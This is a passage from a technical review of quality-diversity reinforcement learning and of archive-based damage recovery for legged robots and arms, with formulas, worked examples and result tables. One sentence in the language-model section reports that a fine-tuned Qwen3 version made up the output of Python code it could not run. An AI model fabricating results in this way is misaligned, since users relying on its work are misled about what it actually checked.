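*Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) have since applied the epistemic POMDP to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. The second paper notes that when an agent adapts during a test episode, any reward it loses by exploring counts against that same episode. The approach also depends on which environments the designer considers plausible. If none of them includes a broken leg, preparing for one earns a policy no extra reward in the model. SMERL's trials need no list of plausible environments, but they succeed only if one of the stored policies can still walk.

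## How are populations of diverse neural-network policies trained?

MAP-Elites uses random mutations, which work well for simple controllers but badly for large neural networks, so most newer algorithms keep its archive and replace some or all of the mutations with steps in a better-chosen direction.

Random mutation is inefficient in large networks because most directions of change barely affect the return. Suppose a mutation adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of n weights. The network moves a distance of about σ√n, but almost all of that movement is at right angles to the gradient, the direction in which return rises fastest. For small steps, a typical mutation changes the return by about σ times the steepness of the slope, and about half of mutations lower it. A step of the same length along the gradient raises the return by about σ√n times the steepness, which is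 about 316 times as much for a network with 100,000 weights.

*Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* tested ordinary MAP-Elites on the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot controlled by a network with about 100,000 weights. The algorithm filled far more cells of an archive organized by foot contact than the version meant to replace it. Even the best policy it found earned a low return, so high coverage doesn't guarantee that an archive contains a useful substitute.

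### Estimating a gradient from many mutations

The replacement, ME-ES, puts evolution strategies inside MAP-Elites. Instead of keeping or discarding each mutation, it combines thousands of them into one estimate of the gradient:

1. Choose a filled cell, favouring high returns or unusual behaviour, and copy its policy θ.
2. Make N = 10,000 noisy versions θ + σε_i, where ε_i is a list of random numbers, and run each for one episode to obtain its score F.
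3. Estimate the gradient as g ≈ (1/(Nσ)) Σ_i F(θ + σε_i) ε_i, and move θ in that direction.
4. Run the updated policy for 30 episodes, average its return and descriptor, and offer it to the archive.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times before choosing another cell.

The formula estimates the slope of the score, as a network with one weight shows. If σ is 0.1 and two versions with ε = +1 and ε = −1 score 12 and 10, the estimate is (12 − 10)/(2 × 0.1) = 10, which is the slope between them. The score can be return or novelty, and the main variant of ME-ES alternates between the two.

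On the ant, ME-ES found policies about as good as those from TD3, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, but worse than those from soft actor-critic. Averaging over 30 episodes also makes it harder for a policy to enter the archive through one lucky run. However, each new policy requires 10,030 episodes, which is about 30 million steps in a maze task with 3,000-step episodes.

### Learning from every step of an episode

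Evolution strategies reduce a whole episode to one number. Deep reinforcement learning can learn from every step, and PGA-MAP-Elites, which Nilsson and Cully introduced in 2021, brings this into the archive. It relies on a critic, a second network Q(s, a) that estimates the discounted return after taking action a in state s. Faldor, Chalumeau and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works:

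1. Whenever a policy runs, store each step (state, action, reward, next state) in a shared memory, the replay buffer.
2. Train the critic on random samples from the buffer, so that Q(s, a) approaches r + γQ(s′, a′). Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that a separate policy, trained only for return, would take there.
3. Copy policies from the archive. Mutate half of them at random, and adjust the other half so that they choose actions with higher critic values.
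4. Run each new policy for one episode and apply the usual archive rule.

The adjustment in step 3 follows the gradient

∇_ψ J = E[ ∇_ψ π_ψ(s) ∇_a Q(s, a) ], with a = π_ψ(s),

where ψ stands for the policy's weights. The critic supplies the effect of a changed action on return, and the network's own structure supplies the effect of changed weights on the action. The policy can therefore take many gradient steps without running a new episode. All policies share the critic, so experience from one gait can help to improve another.

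This critic measures only return, so its gradient pulls every policy towards the same behaviour. Faldor and colleagues describe a robot that must learn to reach many places while using little energy. The policy with the highest return stands still, so the gradient makes the others travel less. Only the random mutations push towards diversity, and they still work poorly on large networks.

Pierrot, Macé and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization*, replaced the random mutations with a gradient for diversity. Their algorithm, QD-PG, keeps a record of the states that policies have visited, and pays each new state a diversity reward:

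r_t^D = Σ_j ‖ψ(s_t) − ψ(s_j)‖.

In this formula, ψ(s) is a short description of a state, such as the robot's position, and the sum is over the nearest recorded states. If the three nearest positions are 1, 2 and 2 units away, the reward for that step is 5. A second shared critic learns to predict these rewards. QD-PG then updates half of the selected policies for return and the other half for diversity.

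On a task where a simulated ant must walk around a dead end, Pierrot and colleagues got a final return of 1,540 with separate updates for quality and diversity, but only 1,013 when they added the two rewards together. They suspect that the two gradients sometimes cancel each other.

QD-PG solved the ant maze in 84 million steps, while ME-ES needed 24 billion, 286 times as many. QD-PG ran for two days on 10 processor cores, and ME-ES ran for the same time on 1,000. The maze archive also provided policies for new goal positions. However, QD-PG's rewards for single states have to add up to something that correlates with the behaviour descriptor. That is easy if the descriptor is the robot's final position, but Pierrot and colleagues struggled to find a suitable state description for the locomotion tasks on which PGA-MAP-Elites had done well. Those tasks use foot contact, the descriptor that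 seems most useful for coping with a broken leg.

### Improving a policy without moving it to another niche

Faldor and colleagues' DCRL-MAP-Elites gives the critic a target descriptor d′ as an extra input. Suppose a trajectory has the observed descriptor d. When the critic learns from it, the algorithm multiplies each reward by

S(d, d′) = exp(−‖d − d′‖ / L),

where L sets how strict the target is. With L = 0.1, a policy that misses its target by 0.1 keeps 37% of its reward, and one that misses by 0.3 keeps 5%. Each archived policy can then follow the critic for its own descriptor, which favours higher return with roughly the same behaviour. The method needs positive rewards, since shrinking a negative reward would make missing the target attractive.

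Training also produces a descriptor-conditioned policy π(s | d), which is a latent-conditioned policy whose extra input has a known meaning. It distils much of the archive into one network. To put its behaviours back into the archive, the algorithm turns it into ordinary policies. The first layer of the network computes

sW₁ + dW₂ + b.

Once d is fixed, dW₂ + b is constant and can serve as the first layer's new bias, so the resulting policy has the same size and shape as the others. In each round, the algorithm creates 64 of these policies for randomly chosen descriptors and adds to the archive any that fill an empty cell or improve on the policy already in one.

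DCRL-MAP-Elites matched or beat every other method tested in coverage and QD score on seven locomotion tasks, with 20 random seeds each. PGA-MAP-Elites found better single policies on two of the tasks. The converted policies all come from one network, so they might share its weaknesses, and neither coverage nor QD score would show this.

PPGA, by Batra and colleagues (2024), uses PPO to estimate separate gradients for return and for each descriptor value. This is possible when a descriptor adds up signals from individual steps, such as whether a foot is on the ground, because the algorithm can treat each signal as if it were a reward. From one current policy, PPGA makes many branches of the form

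θ + c₀∇f + c₁∇b₁ + c₂∇b₂ + …,

where f is return, the b's are descriptor values, and the c's are random coefficients. An evolutionary search learns which coefficients improve the archive most, and PPO then moves the current policy accordingly.

In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran PPGA with 300 branches per round. On a simulated humanoid, PPGA's best policy had a return of 9,907, the highest of any method in their comparison. But on the ant, only two policies in its archive, on average, reached a quarter of the best known return.

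### Where descriptors come from

The algorithms above all rely on hand-designed descriptors. Designing one takes knowledge of the task, and the choice rules out other kinds of variety.

AURORA, by Grillotti and Cully (2022), learns a descriptor with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input to a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. The autoencoder trains on states that the policies visited. The compressed form of an episode's last state becomes the descriptor, so two walkers that end in the same pose get the same descriptor even if they used different gaits. A later version, LSTM-AURORA, encodes the whole trajectory.

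*AutoQD* instead describes a policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action. This is the policy's occupancy measure:

ρ^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a | π).

To compare two occupancy measures, AutoQD uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With x and x′ drawn from the first measure and y and y′ from the second,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)], where k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²).

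The kernel k is 1 for identical state-action pairs and close to 0 for distant ones. If two policies each stayed at a single pair, and those pairs were σ apart, k would be 0.607 and the MMD would be √(2 − 2 × 0.607), or about 0.89. The MMD would be 0 if the pairs coincided and would approach 1.41 as they moved farther apart.

Computing this for every pair of policies would be slow, and it would not give each policy coordinates of its own. AutoQD therefore approximates the kernel with D random Fourier features, which are cosine waves with random directions and offsets:

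φ(s, a) = √(2/D) [cos(w₁·[s; a] + b₁), …, cos(w_D·[s; a] + b_D)].

Averaging them over n episodes gives an embedding of the policy, and the distance between two embeddings approximates the MMD:

ψ^π = (1/n) Σ_j (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t^j, a_t^j), and ‖ψ^π₁ − ψ^π₂‖ ≈ MMD(ρ^π₁, ρ^π₂).

The experiments used 100 features and five episodes per policy. AutoQD then reduces the embedding to a few numbers that capture the largest differences, using a form of principal component analysis that gives more weight to policies with high returns. It recalculates this reduction several times as the archive grows.

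On six simulated tasks, AutoQD's collections scored higher than those from hand-designed descriptors, even when the QD score was calculated using the hand-designed ones. Its policies also held up comparatively well in one simulated test with altered friction and mass. However, large differences between policies were not always useful. On the half-cheetah, for example, AutoQD found many ways to slide slowly forward. It also relied on an evolutionary optimiser, so the researchers had to restrict the networks by making all weights along each diagonal of a layer equal. This leaves a 128 × 128 layer with 255 free weights instead of 16,384.

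Learning a descriptor doesn't solve the problem from Pong either. Two policies that produce the same states and actions throughout training have identical occupancy measures, so AutoQD would compute a distance of zero between them.

### Diversity without a grid

With large networks, an archive of thousands of policies becomes expensive to train and store. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, proposed an objective for a small population that needs no cells. They treat each policy as a lamp in behaviour space, with a brightness equal to its quality f_n. The value at a point b is the brightest light that reaches it, and the Soft QD score adds up these values over the whole space:

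v(b) = max_n f_n exp(−‖b − b_n‖²/2σ²), and S = ∫ v(b) db.

Adding or improving a policy never lowers the score. As σ shrinks towards zero, the score approaches the ordinary QD score on a very fine grid, up to a constant factor.

The integral is hard to maximise directly, so Hedayatian and Nikolaidis derived a lower bound. Without a constant factor, it is

Σ_n f_n − Σ_{i<j} √(f_i f_j) exp(−‖b_i − b_j‖²/ℓ²),

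where ℓ² = 8σ². The first sum rewards quality, and the second penalises pairs of good policies that behave alike. For two policies with qualities 100 and 64, the bound is 84 if they behave identically, about 135 if they are ℓ apart, and about 163 at twice that distance.

RePPO, which Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues published in October 2026, turns this bound into a reward for each policy. It needs descriptors that add up signals m(s, a) from individual steps, as PPGA does. The researchers prove that the gradient of the bound for policy k equals an ordinary policy gradient under the shaped reward

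r̃_k(s, a) = W_k r(s, a) + c_k · m(s, a).

The vector c_k points away from similar, high-quality policies:

c_k = Σ_{i≠k} (2√(f_k f_i)/ℓ²) exp(−‖b_k − b_i‖²/ℓ²) (b_k − b_i).

If a policy's neighbours all keep the left foot on the ground more than it does, c_k makes contact with that foot count against it. The weight on the task reward is

W_k = 1 − ½ Σ_{i≠k} √(f_i/f_k) exp(−‖b_k − b_i‖²/ℓ²).

This exact weight made training collapse. When policies overlap, W_k can become negative, and training then rewards the policy for doing the task badly. For example, four equally good policies with the same behaviour each have W_k = 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. Such overlap is common early in training, and once a humanoid has learned to fall over immediately, it does not recover. With the exact weight, the best humanoid policy reached an average return of 282, compared with 8,336 when Hedayatian and colleagues fixed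 W_k at 1. RePPO uses the fixed weight, so it no longer follows the exact gradient of the bound.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run every policy, and update running averages of its return and descriptor.
2. Calculate how strongly each policy's nearest neighbours (eight in most experiments) repel it, and limit the total force so that it cannot overwhelm the task.
3. Use separate critics to estimate how much better or worse than expected each action was for the task and for each behaviour signal. Rescale these estimates, and add them using the repulsion as weights.
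4. Update each policy with PPO.

Without repulsion, the algorithm is the same as training several independent PPO policies, which makes it possible to measure the cost of diversity directly.

### What diversity costs

Hedayatian and colleagues trained 32 policies on each of four locomotion tasks, using 2.05 billion steps per task, or about 64 million per policy. They used foot contact as the descriptor and measured diversity with the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of different behaviours and equals 1 if all policies behave identically. The table compares RePPO with 32 independent PPO policies, averaged over five seeds.

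| Task | Mean return, independent | Mean return, RePPO | Change in mean | Change in best return | Vendi Score, independent | Vendi Score, RePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,683 | 3,011 | −18% | −6% | 1.10 | 1.82 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,125 | 4,419 | −52% | −6% | 1.04 | 6.02 |
| Humanoid | 6,744 | 6,130 | −9% | −5% | 1.28 | 6.38 |
| Walker2D | 6,191 | 4,035 | −35% | +2% | 1.15 | 4.59 |

Repulsion reduced the mean return by between 9% and 52% but reduced the best return only slightly. The means leave out weak policies, so they understate the loss on the ant, where only 12 of RePPO's 32 policies reached a quarter of the best known return, compared with 18 of the independent ones. The independent policies had Vendi Scores close to 1, so different random seeds produced almost no variety in foot contact.

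RePPO also had the highest product of mean return and Vendi Score on all four tasks, though DCRL-MAP-Elites came close on HalfCheetah and was more diverse on the ant and Walker2D. This measure puts archives at a disadvantage because it counts the mediocre policies they keep by design, which a user can ignore. However, a small population is more practical for a robot that can run only a few trials, because trying each of 32 policies once takes only 32 episodes.

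More repulsion did not always help. On the humanoid, raising the repulsion limit from 0.1 to 1 increased the Vendi Score from 3.9 to 6.3 with little effect on mean return. Raising it to 8 added only 0.4 to the score and cut mean return by about a quarter.

The next table shows what the methods needed in these experiments. Parameter counts for the image-based policies include their critics.

| Method and task | Environment steps | Parameters per policy | Maximum number of policies |
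|---|---|---|---|
| PGA-MAP-Elites, locomotion | 2.05 billion | about 20,000–50,000 | 2,500 (10,000 on the ant) |
| DCRL-MAP-Elites, locomotion | 2.05 billion | about 20,000–50,000 | 1,024 |
| PPGA, locomotion | 2.74 billion | about 20,000–50,000 | 2,500 (10,000 on the ant) |
| RePPO, locomotion | 2.05 billion | about 20,000–50,000 | 32 |
| RePPO, locomotion from images | 262 million | 2.5 million | 16 |
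| RePPO, Atari from images | 80 million | 1.69 million | 8 |

An archive of 1,000 separate Atari networks would contain 1.69 billion parameters. RefQD, the archive method that Hedayatian and colleagues tested on Atari, needs fewer because its policies share every layer except the last. It averaged 17 points in Boxing, while RePPO averaged 91 with slightly fewer steps.

### Seaquest and language models

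Diversity can also improve the best policy. In Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine, all the independently trained PPO policies stayed near the sea floor. RePPO's descriptor included depth, and repulsion pushed some policies upwards. In four of five runs, the best RePPO policy stayed just below the surface and outscored every independent policy. RePPO's best score averaged 3,382, compared with 1,907 for independent training. In Boxing, Asterix and Ms. Pac-Man, the best scores were about the same with and without repulsion.

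None of these experiments changed the environment after training, so they don't show whether RePPO's populations are more robust. The closest evidence comes from language models tested on mathematics problems that were not used in training. Hedayatian and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of each of two models, Qwen3-1.7B and Granite-4.1-3B, by training small sets of added weights. Training rewarded correct answers, and the descriptors measured how much a correct solution used program code, explicit checking, mathematical symbols and structured formatting.

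The versions developed different styles. A simple classifier correctly identified which of the five Qwen3 versions had written a solution 82% of the time, compared with 41% for independently trained versions and 20% by chance. Both models' average accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

The diverse populations solved about as many problems as the independent ones, though they should have solved more if their five versions had failed on different problems. With eight attempts per version, the diverse Qwen3 population solved 71.5% of the problems at least once, and the independent one solved 71.3%. For Granite, the diverse population solved 79.1% and the independent one 79.3%. On one problem about seating arrangements, all the diverse Qwen3 versions used the same method and differed only in how they presented it. One version added Python code to 92% of its solutions, usually after it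 had worked out the answer. It couldn't run the code, so it made up the output, which matched the program's real output only about half the time.

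## Can a damaged robot recover by choosing from stored behaviours?

A six-legged robot that loses a leg can often walk again after about a minute of trying gaits from an archive. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) showed this in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, and later work on damage recovery builds on their method, Intelligent Trial and Error. The method creates the archive in simulation before the robot is deployed. After damage, the archive supplies candidate gaits and an initial estimate of how well each will perform.

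Each gait's controller was a list of 36 numbers, six per leg, rather than a deep network. The numbers set the size and timing of a repeating motion at the joints, and the motors followed this pattern whatever the robot sensed. The results are therefore direct evidence about searching an archive after damage, but only indirect evidence about policies from deep reinforcement learning.

### How Intelligent Trial and Error works

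Cully and colleagues built the archive with MAP-Elites. The descriptor was foot contact, with five possible values for each of the six feet, which gives 15,625 cells. Quality was the distance walked in five seconds. The algorithm tried 40 million gaits on a simulated, undamaged robot on flat ground and filled about 13,000 cells. This took two weeks on a 16-core computer. Allard, Smith and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* that the same number of trials on a real robot would take 6.3 years of walking.

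The robot starts searching the archive when its speed drops by more than a threshold set by the user. It only needs to measure its speed and does not have to identify the damage. Each trial takes about eight seconds, so trying all 13,000 gaits would take more than a day. The robot instead uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the maximum of an unknown function with few tests.

The method relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every gait x a predicted speed μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). Before the first test, the predicted speed is P(x), the speed that the archive recorded in simulation, and the uncertainty is 1 for every gait. After t tests the model becomes

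μ_t(x) = P(x) + kᵀ K⁻¹ (measured speeds − archive speeds of the tested gaits),

σ_t²(x) = 1 − kᵀ K⁻¹ k.

The vector k holds the similarity between gait x and each tested gait. The matrix K holds the similarities among the tested gaits, with 0.001 added along its diagonal to allow for noisy measurements. Similarity depends on the distance d between two descriptors:

k(d) = (1 + √5d/ρ + 5d²/3ρ²) exp(−√5d/ρ), with ρ = 0.4.

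If a tested gait is slower than its archive speed, the model lowers its predictions for that gait and similar ones. The value of ρ sets how far this correction spreads. One test noticeably changes the predictions for about 10% of the archive when ρ is 0.4, and for 80% when ρ is 0.8. The higher value makes the search quicker but more likely to wrongly dismiss a good gait.

The robot next tests the gait with the highest μ(x) + κσ(x), where μ(x) is the gait's predicted speed, σ(x) is the uncertainty of that prediction, and κ = 0.05. The small κ favours gaits with high predicted speeds over gaits with uncertain ones, since most of the exploring already happened in simulation. The search stops when the best measured speed reaches 90% of the highest predicted speed in the archive, or after 20 tests.

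An invented archive of four gaits shows one update. The gaits differ only in how long the left middle leg touches the ground, and that leg has just broken. The robot first tries gait A, which has the highest archive speed, 0.40 metres per second, but it measures only 0.10. After a single test, the formula for the mean reduces to

μ₁(x) = P(x) + k(d) × (0.10 − 0.40)/1.001.

Gait B is 0.25 away from A, so its similarity to A is 0.754. Its predicted speed falls by 0.226, from 0.38 to 0.154.

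| Gait | Ground contact of broken leg | Archive speed | Similarity to A | Predicted speed after testing A | Uncertainty | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.03 | 0.102 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.754 | 0.154 | 0.66 | 0.187 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.391 | 0.223 | 0.92 | 0.269 |
| D | 0 | 0.30 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.99 | 0.299 |

The robot keeps searching because 0.10 is far below 90% of 0.250. It tries gait D, which had the lowest archive speed but does not use the broken leg. Suppose D reaches 0.27. After a second update, no gait has a predicted speed above 0.27, so the search ends with D.

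The stopping rule compares the test result with the model's current predictions, not with the robot's speed before the damage. Every failed test lowers some of those predictions, which also lowers the standard for success. The search can therefore correctly end with a slow gait if the model predicts nothing better in the archive.

### Recovery on a hexapod and an arm

Cully and colleagues tested a physical hexapod in six conditions. They did 40 runs in each condition, five with each of eight separately built archives. The table compares the median speed after the search with that of a standard hand-designed gait.

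| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | After the search (m/s) | Share of the 0.32 m/s found without damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 | 100% |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 | 75% |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 | 69% |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 53% |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 | 94% |

The median search took 8 trials and 66 seconds when the robot had a shortened, unpowered or missing leg, or two missing legs. The repaired robot needed 3.5 trials and 29 seconds. Only 2 of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 trials. When a middle leg was missing, many of the gaits that were still fast came from the cells for gaits that use that leg least, as expected from the argument for the foot-contact descriptor.

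The hand-designed gait is a weak comparison, since nobody had optimised it to the same degree. A more informative comparison would also have included the speed of the archive's best gait on each damaged robot without any search.

The second robot was an arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. Its descriptor was the final position of the gripper, so the archive held one arm posture for each of more than 11,000 positions. Cully and colleagues tested 14 kinds of damage, in which joints were stuck, offset by 45 degrees, or both, using 15 archives for each kind. For 12 of the 14 kinds, the gripper came within 5 cm of the bin's centre in every run, and the median search took fewer than 11 trials, or 27.5 seconds. For the other two, it succeeded in 60% and 80% of runs.

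In both failures, the postures that would have worked on the damaged arm were very different from any in the archive. This is partly because the descriptor records where the gripper ends up but not how the arm gets there, so the archive keeps no alternative postures for the same position. The arm can recover only if a posture stored for another position happens to reach the bin after the damage.

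### How much the archive contributed

Cully and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and tested each version in 480 runs on a simulated hexapod that lost each of its legs in turn. The table gives the median best speed found after 17 trials and after 150.

| Version | After 17 trials (m/s) | After 150 trials (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Archive, gaits chosen at random | 0.21 | 0.26 |
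| Archive, Bayesian optimisation without the archive speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Archive, policy gradient | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| No archive, Bayesian optimisation over 36 parameters | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| No archive, policy gradient over 36 parameters | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Most of the benefit came from the archive. Picking 17 gaits from it at random and keeping the best gave 81% of the full method's speed. Bayesian optimisation added the rest, but only when it used the speeds stored in the archive as its starting estimates. Without them it did no better than random choice, because 17 tests are too few to learn how speed varies across a six-dimensional space.

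However, the two searches without an archive started from random parameter settings. A real robot could at least start from the gait it was using before the damage. The experiment therefore shows that using an archive works better than starting from random settings, but it doesn't show that an archive works better than adjusting the old gait.

The choice of descriptor mattered little. Cully and colleagues tried ten alternatives to foot contact, such as the energy used by each leg and the tilt of the body. After 17 trials, the median speed with each alternative was within 17% of the median with foot contact. Descriptors that combined six measurements, drawn at random from 63, came within 4.2%. But all 63 described how the legs or the body moved, so even a random choice was likely to separate gaits that load the legs differently. The arm's failures show that a less suitable descriptor can leave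 out the behaviour the robot needs.

Bossens, Mouret and Tarapore (2020) take the opposite view in *Learning behaviour-performance maps with meta-evolution*, calling the choice of descriptor essential for adaptation. Their method evolves the descriptor as a weighted combination of 15 basic measurements. To score each candidate, it samples gaits from the resulting archive and averages their speed on a simulated hexapod with two types of leg damage. They report that the evolved descriptors produced fast gaits with and without damage. Because the score rewards individual gaits that still work after damage, the method selects for robust gaits as well as varied ones. Unlike Intelligent Trial and Error, it needs examples of damage in advance.

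### Does a larger archive help?

A larger archive offers more alternatives, but the same amount of computation is then spread across improving more gaits. Mailer, Nitschke and Raw (2021) compared archives with 20,000 and 40,000 niches in *Evolving Gaits for Damage Control in a Hexapod Robot*. They built 20 archives of each size, using 40 million evaluations per archive, and tested them in simulation on all 21 combinations of one or two failed legs, with each failed leg locked in a raised position.

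When one leg failed, or two legs with at least one working leg between them, the smaller archives gave faster gaits in about the same number of trials. When two neighbouring legs failed, the hardest case, both sizes gave similar speeds, but the larger archives needed fewer trials. More variety seems to help mainly with severe damage. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety, because each niche in the smaller archives received twice as many evaluations on average.

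Mailer and colleagues also ran six tests on a physical robot. Even without damage, it needed 9 to 12 trials to settle on a gait, compared with a median of 3 for Cully and colleagues' undamaged robot. Its feet slipped on the laboratory carpet, while the simulated floor had high friction, so the robot used some of its trials to correct for errors in the simulator. After adapting to one or two leg failures, it still walked twice as fast as with its standard gait.

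In 2025, Nitschke and other researchers at the University of Cape Town extended the comparison to five types of controller and four archive sizes, from 5,000 to 40,000 niches (Pouroullis, Blore et al., *Automating Damage Recovery in a Legged Robot*). Some controllers used oscillators, which produce rhythmic motion much as the 36-parameter gaits do. Others were neural networks that received the current angles of the 18 joints and a clock signal, and output new angles.

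In every damage scenario, the best combination was a 10,000-niche archive of neural networks trained by NEAT, an evolutionary method that changes both the connections and their weights. Its gaits averaged 68% of the maximum speed. These networks had a rescaled QD score of 0.90 with 10,000 niches and 0.74 with 40,000, while the plain oscillators never scored above 0.19. So the method works with neural networks too, at least in simulation, but these networks were small and were trained by evolution rather than reinforcement learning. Every archive again had a budget of 40 million evaluations, so the largest ones may have done worse only because they needed more.

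### Several archives, and archives in layers

Intelligent Trial and Error searches for one replacement gait, and somebody has to return the robot to its starting position after every trial. A robot at work also has to turn and avoid obstacles, and there may be nobody to carry it back. Reset-free Trial and Error, a 2018 method, stores one policy for each nearby destination instead of many ways to walk forward. After damage, a Gaussian process learns where each policy now leads. If a policy that used to go straight now turns right, for example, a planning algorithm can use it for right turns. *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics* (Kaushik, Desreumaux and Mouret, 2019) reports that a hexapod with one blocked leg recovered about 78% of its capability this way.

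Kaushik and colleagues point out that a single archive may hold no policy that works in the new situation, or may give such poor predictions that learning takes longer than it would with better ones. Their algorithm, APROL, prepares many archives in simulation, each for a different situation, such as a missing leg or a slippery floor. It then repeats three steps:

1. Use the movements observed so far to judge which archives fit the current situation.
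2. Choose the policy that is most promising for reaching the goal, given both the fit of its archive and its corrected prediction.
3. Run the policy without a reset, and update the models for all the archives.

In simulation, APROL took less time than Reset-free Trial and Error and several single-archive methods to push unfamiliar objects with an arm and to walk a damaged hexapod to a goal. Kaushik and colleagues also demonstrated it on a real damaged hexapod that had to avoid obstacles. The robot's actual situation doesn't have to be one of those prepared in advance, but it helps if a similar one was. APROL therefore loses part of the original appeal of an archive, which is that nobody has to foresee the damage. It combines varied policies with varied training conditions, whereas rapid motor adaptation, for example, trains a single policy under varied conditions.

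Allard and colleagues wanted one archive to offer both many destinations and many ways of reaching each. A single grid that covers both becomes very large. Their Hierarchical Trial and Error splits it into three layers:

- The bottom layer stores one-second movements of a single leg.
- The middle layer combines six leg movements into one second of walking. It sorts the results by where the robot ends up and by which legs touch the ground for more than 30% of the time.
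- The top layer chains three of these one-second walks to reach a destination.

The top layer specifies only the displacement for each second. The robot can therefore replace a walk in the middle layer with another that produces the same displacement using different legs. There are 64 patterns of leg use, though some are physically impossible, such as walking on no legs. After each movement, the robot uses a Gaussian process to update its predictions of which patterns the damage affects least.

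The top layer held about 3,000 solutions and covered more destinations than a single-layer archive of 72,500 with the same descriptors. Allard and colleagues then removed a leg from a physical hexapod and had it navigate a maze. In the hardest cases the hierarchical method needed 43% fewer actions than the best alternative, and 20% fewer in simulation. It also had 78% fewer complete failures. The controllers were again periodic motions rather than neural networks.

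### A deep network that learns its skills on a real robot

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing deep reinforcement learning. Its system, URSA, trains a latent-conditioned policy directly on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. Five hours of walking were enough for training because URSA also learns a model of the robot's dynamics and trains the policy mostly on trajectories simulated with that model.

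URSA learns its own descriptor. An autoencoder compresses the joint angles and body height into two numbers, and a skill z is the average of these numbers over time. A stored set of 4,096 varied skill descriptions takes the place of an archive of networks. For each z drawn from around this set, training solves

maximise V(s, z), subject to ‖(1 − γ)ψ(s, z) − z‖ ≤ δ and C(s, z) ≤ 0.

V is the expected return. ψ is the expected discounted sum of the two descriptor numbers, so (1 − γ)ψ is their average. The first constraint keeps the behaviour within δ of the requested skill. C is the expected cost of unsafe states, such as falling over.

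After damage, the robot used Intelligent Trial and Error to search for a suitable value of z. The researchers compared URSA with DayDreamer, which learns one policy in the same way, and with DOMiNiC, which learned eight policies whose returns all had to be close to the best. URSA performed best under 5 of 9 kinds of damage in simulation and 3 of 5 on the real robot. In one real run with a damaged leg, the robot recovered within eight trials.

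The advantage is modest. The real-robot results come from only two training runs per method, and URSA also outperformed DayDreamer when the robot was undamaged, so part of its lead may come from having learned to walk better. When whole legs failed in simulation, DOMiNiC's eight near-optimal policies did better than URSA's much larger and more varied set. In the SMERL run, by contrast, the most useful backup was a mediocre policy.

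Grillotti and colleagues attribute part of the problem to using a single network for all the skills. Some skills use similar gaits that depend on the same legs, so they fail together when one of those legs breaks. The variety of skills also depends on the autoencoder's input. If the input leaves out the rear leg joints, for example, the skills will probably not differ in how they use the rear legs.

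### Choosing from 24 gaits after irreversible damage

A gait that looks good for a second may fail soon afterwards. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, October 2026) addresses this problem in a simulated hexapod that loses a whole leg, loses the lower part of a leg, or has a leg locked in place. The robot has to continue from whatever position the damage leaves it in.

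The robot chooses from 24 gaits, all variations on the best gait for the intact body. This is a small pool of candidates rather than an archive from quality-diversity search. Before the test, Kim ran gaits for 12 seconds each under 81 combinations of damage, leg, friction and timing, which gave 1,944 records. Gaussian processes then learned to predict long-term results, such as survival and late performance, from the damage and the gait's settings. The robot uses these predictions as follows:

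1. Rank the gaits by cautious estimates, which subtract part of the uncertainty from each prediction.
2. Try the top gait for 0.75 seconds, and for another 0.75 seconds if it looks viable.
3. Update the predictions, and walk with the best gait so far for 0.75 seconds.
4. Repeat up to ten times, stopping early if the walking deteriorates or two trials in a row fail.

The final test used 108 tasks with legs and friction levels that were not in the records. Kim measured the chosen gait for three more seconds and combined its speed, straightness, energy use and stability into a score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.05 or less counted as a failure. The next table compares the profile-guided method with a baseline modelled on Intelligent Trial and Error and with keeping the default gait.

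| Comparison | Final quality | Failure rate | Average quality during and after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline modelled on Intelligent Trial and Error | +0.106 | −27.8 points | +0.044 |
| No adaptation | +0.086 | −17.6 points | +0.009 (inconclusive) |

The baseline ended 0.02 lower in quality than a robot that did nothing, and it failed about 10 percentage points more often. Trial and error can evidently do harm when each trial changes the robot's position and short tests are misleading.

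But this is weak evidence against the original method, which Kim did not try to reproduce. The baseline had 24 similar gaits instead of 13,000 different ones. Its descriptor measured overall symmetry and rhythm but not the use of each leg, so the model could not learn to avoid gaits that rely on the broken leg. The profile-guided method was also given information about which leg was affected and how, while the baseline was not.

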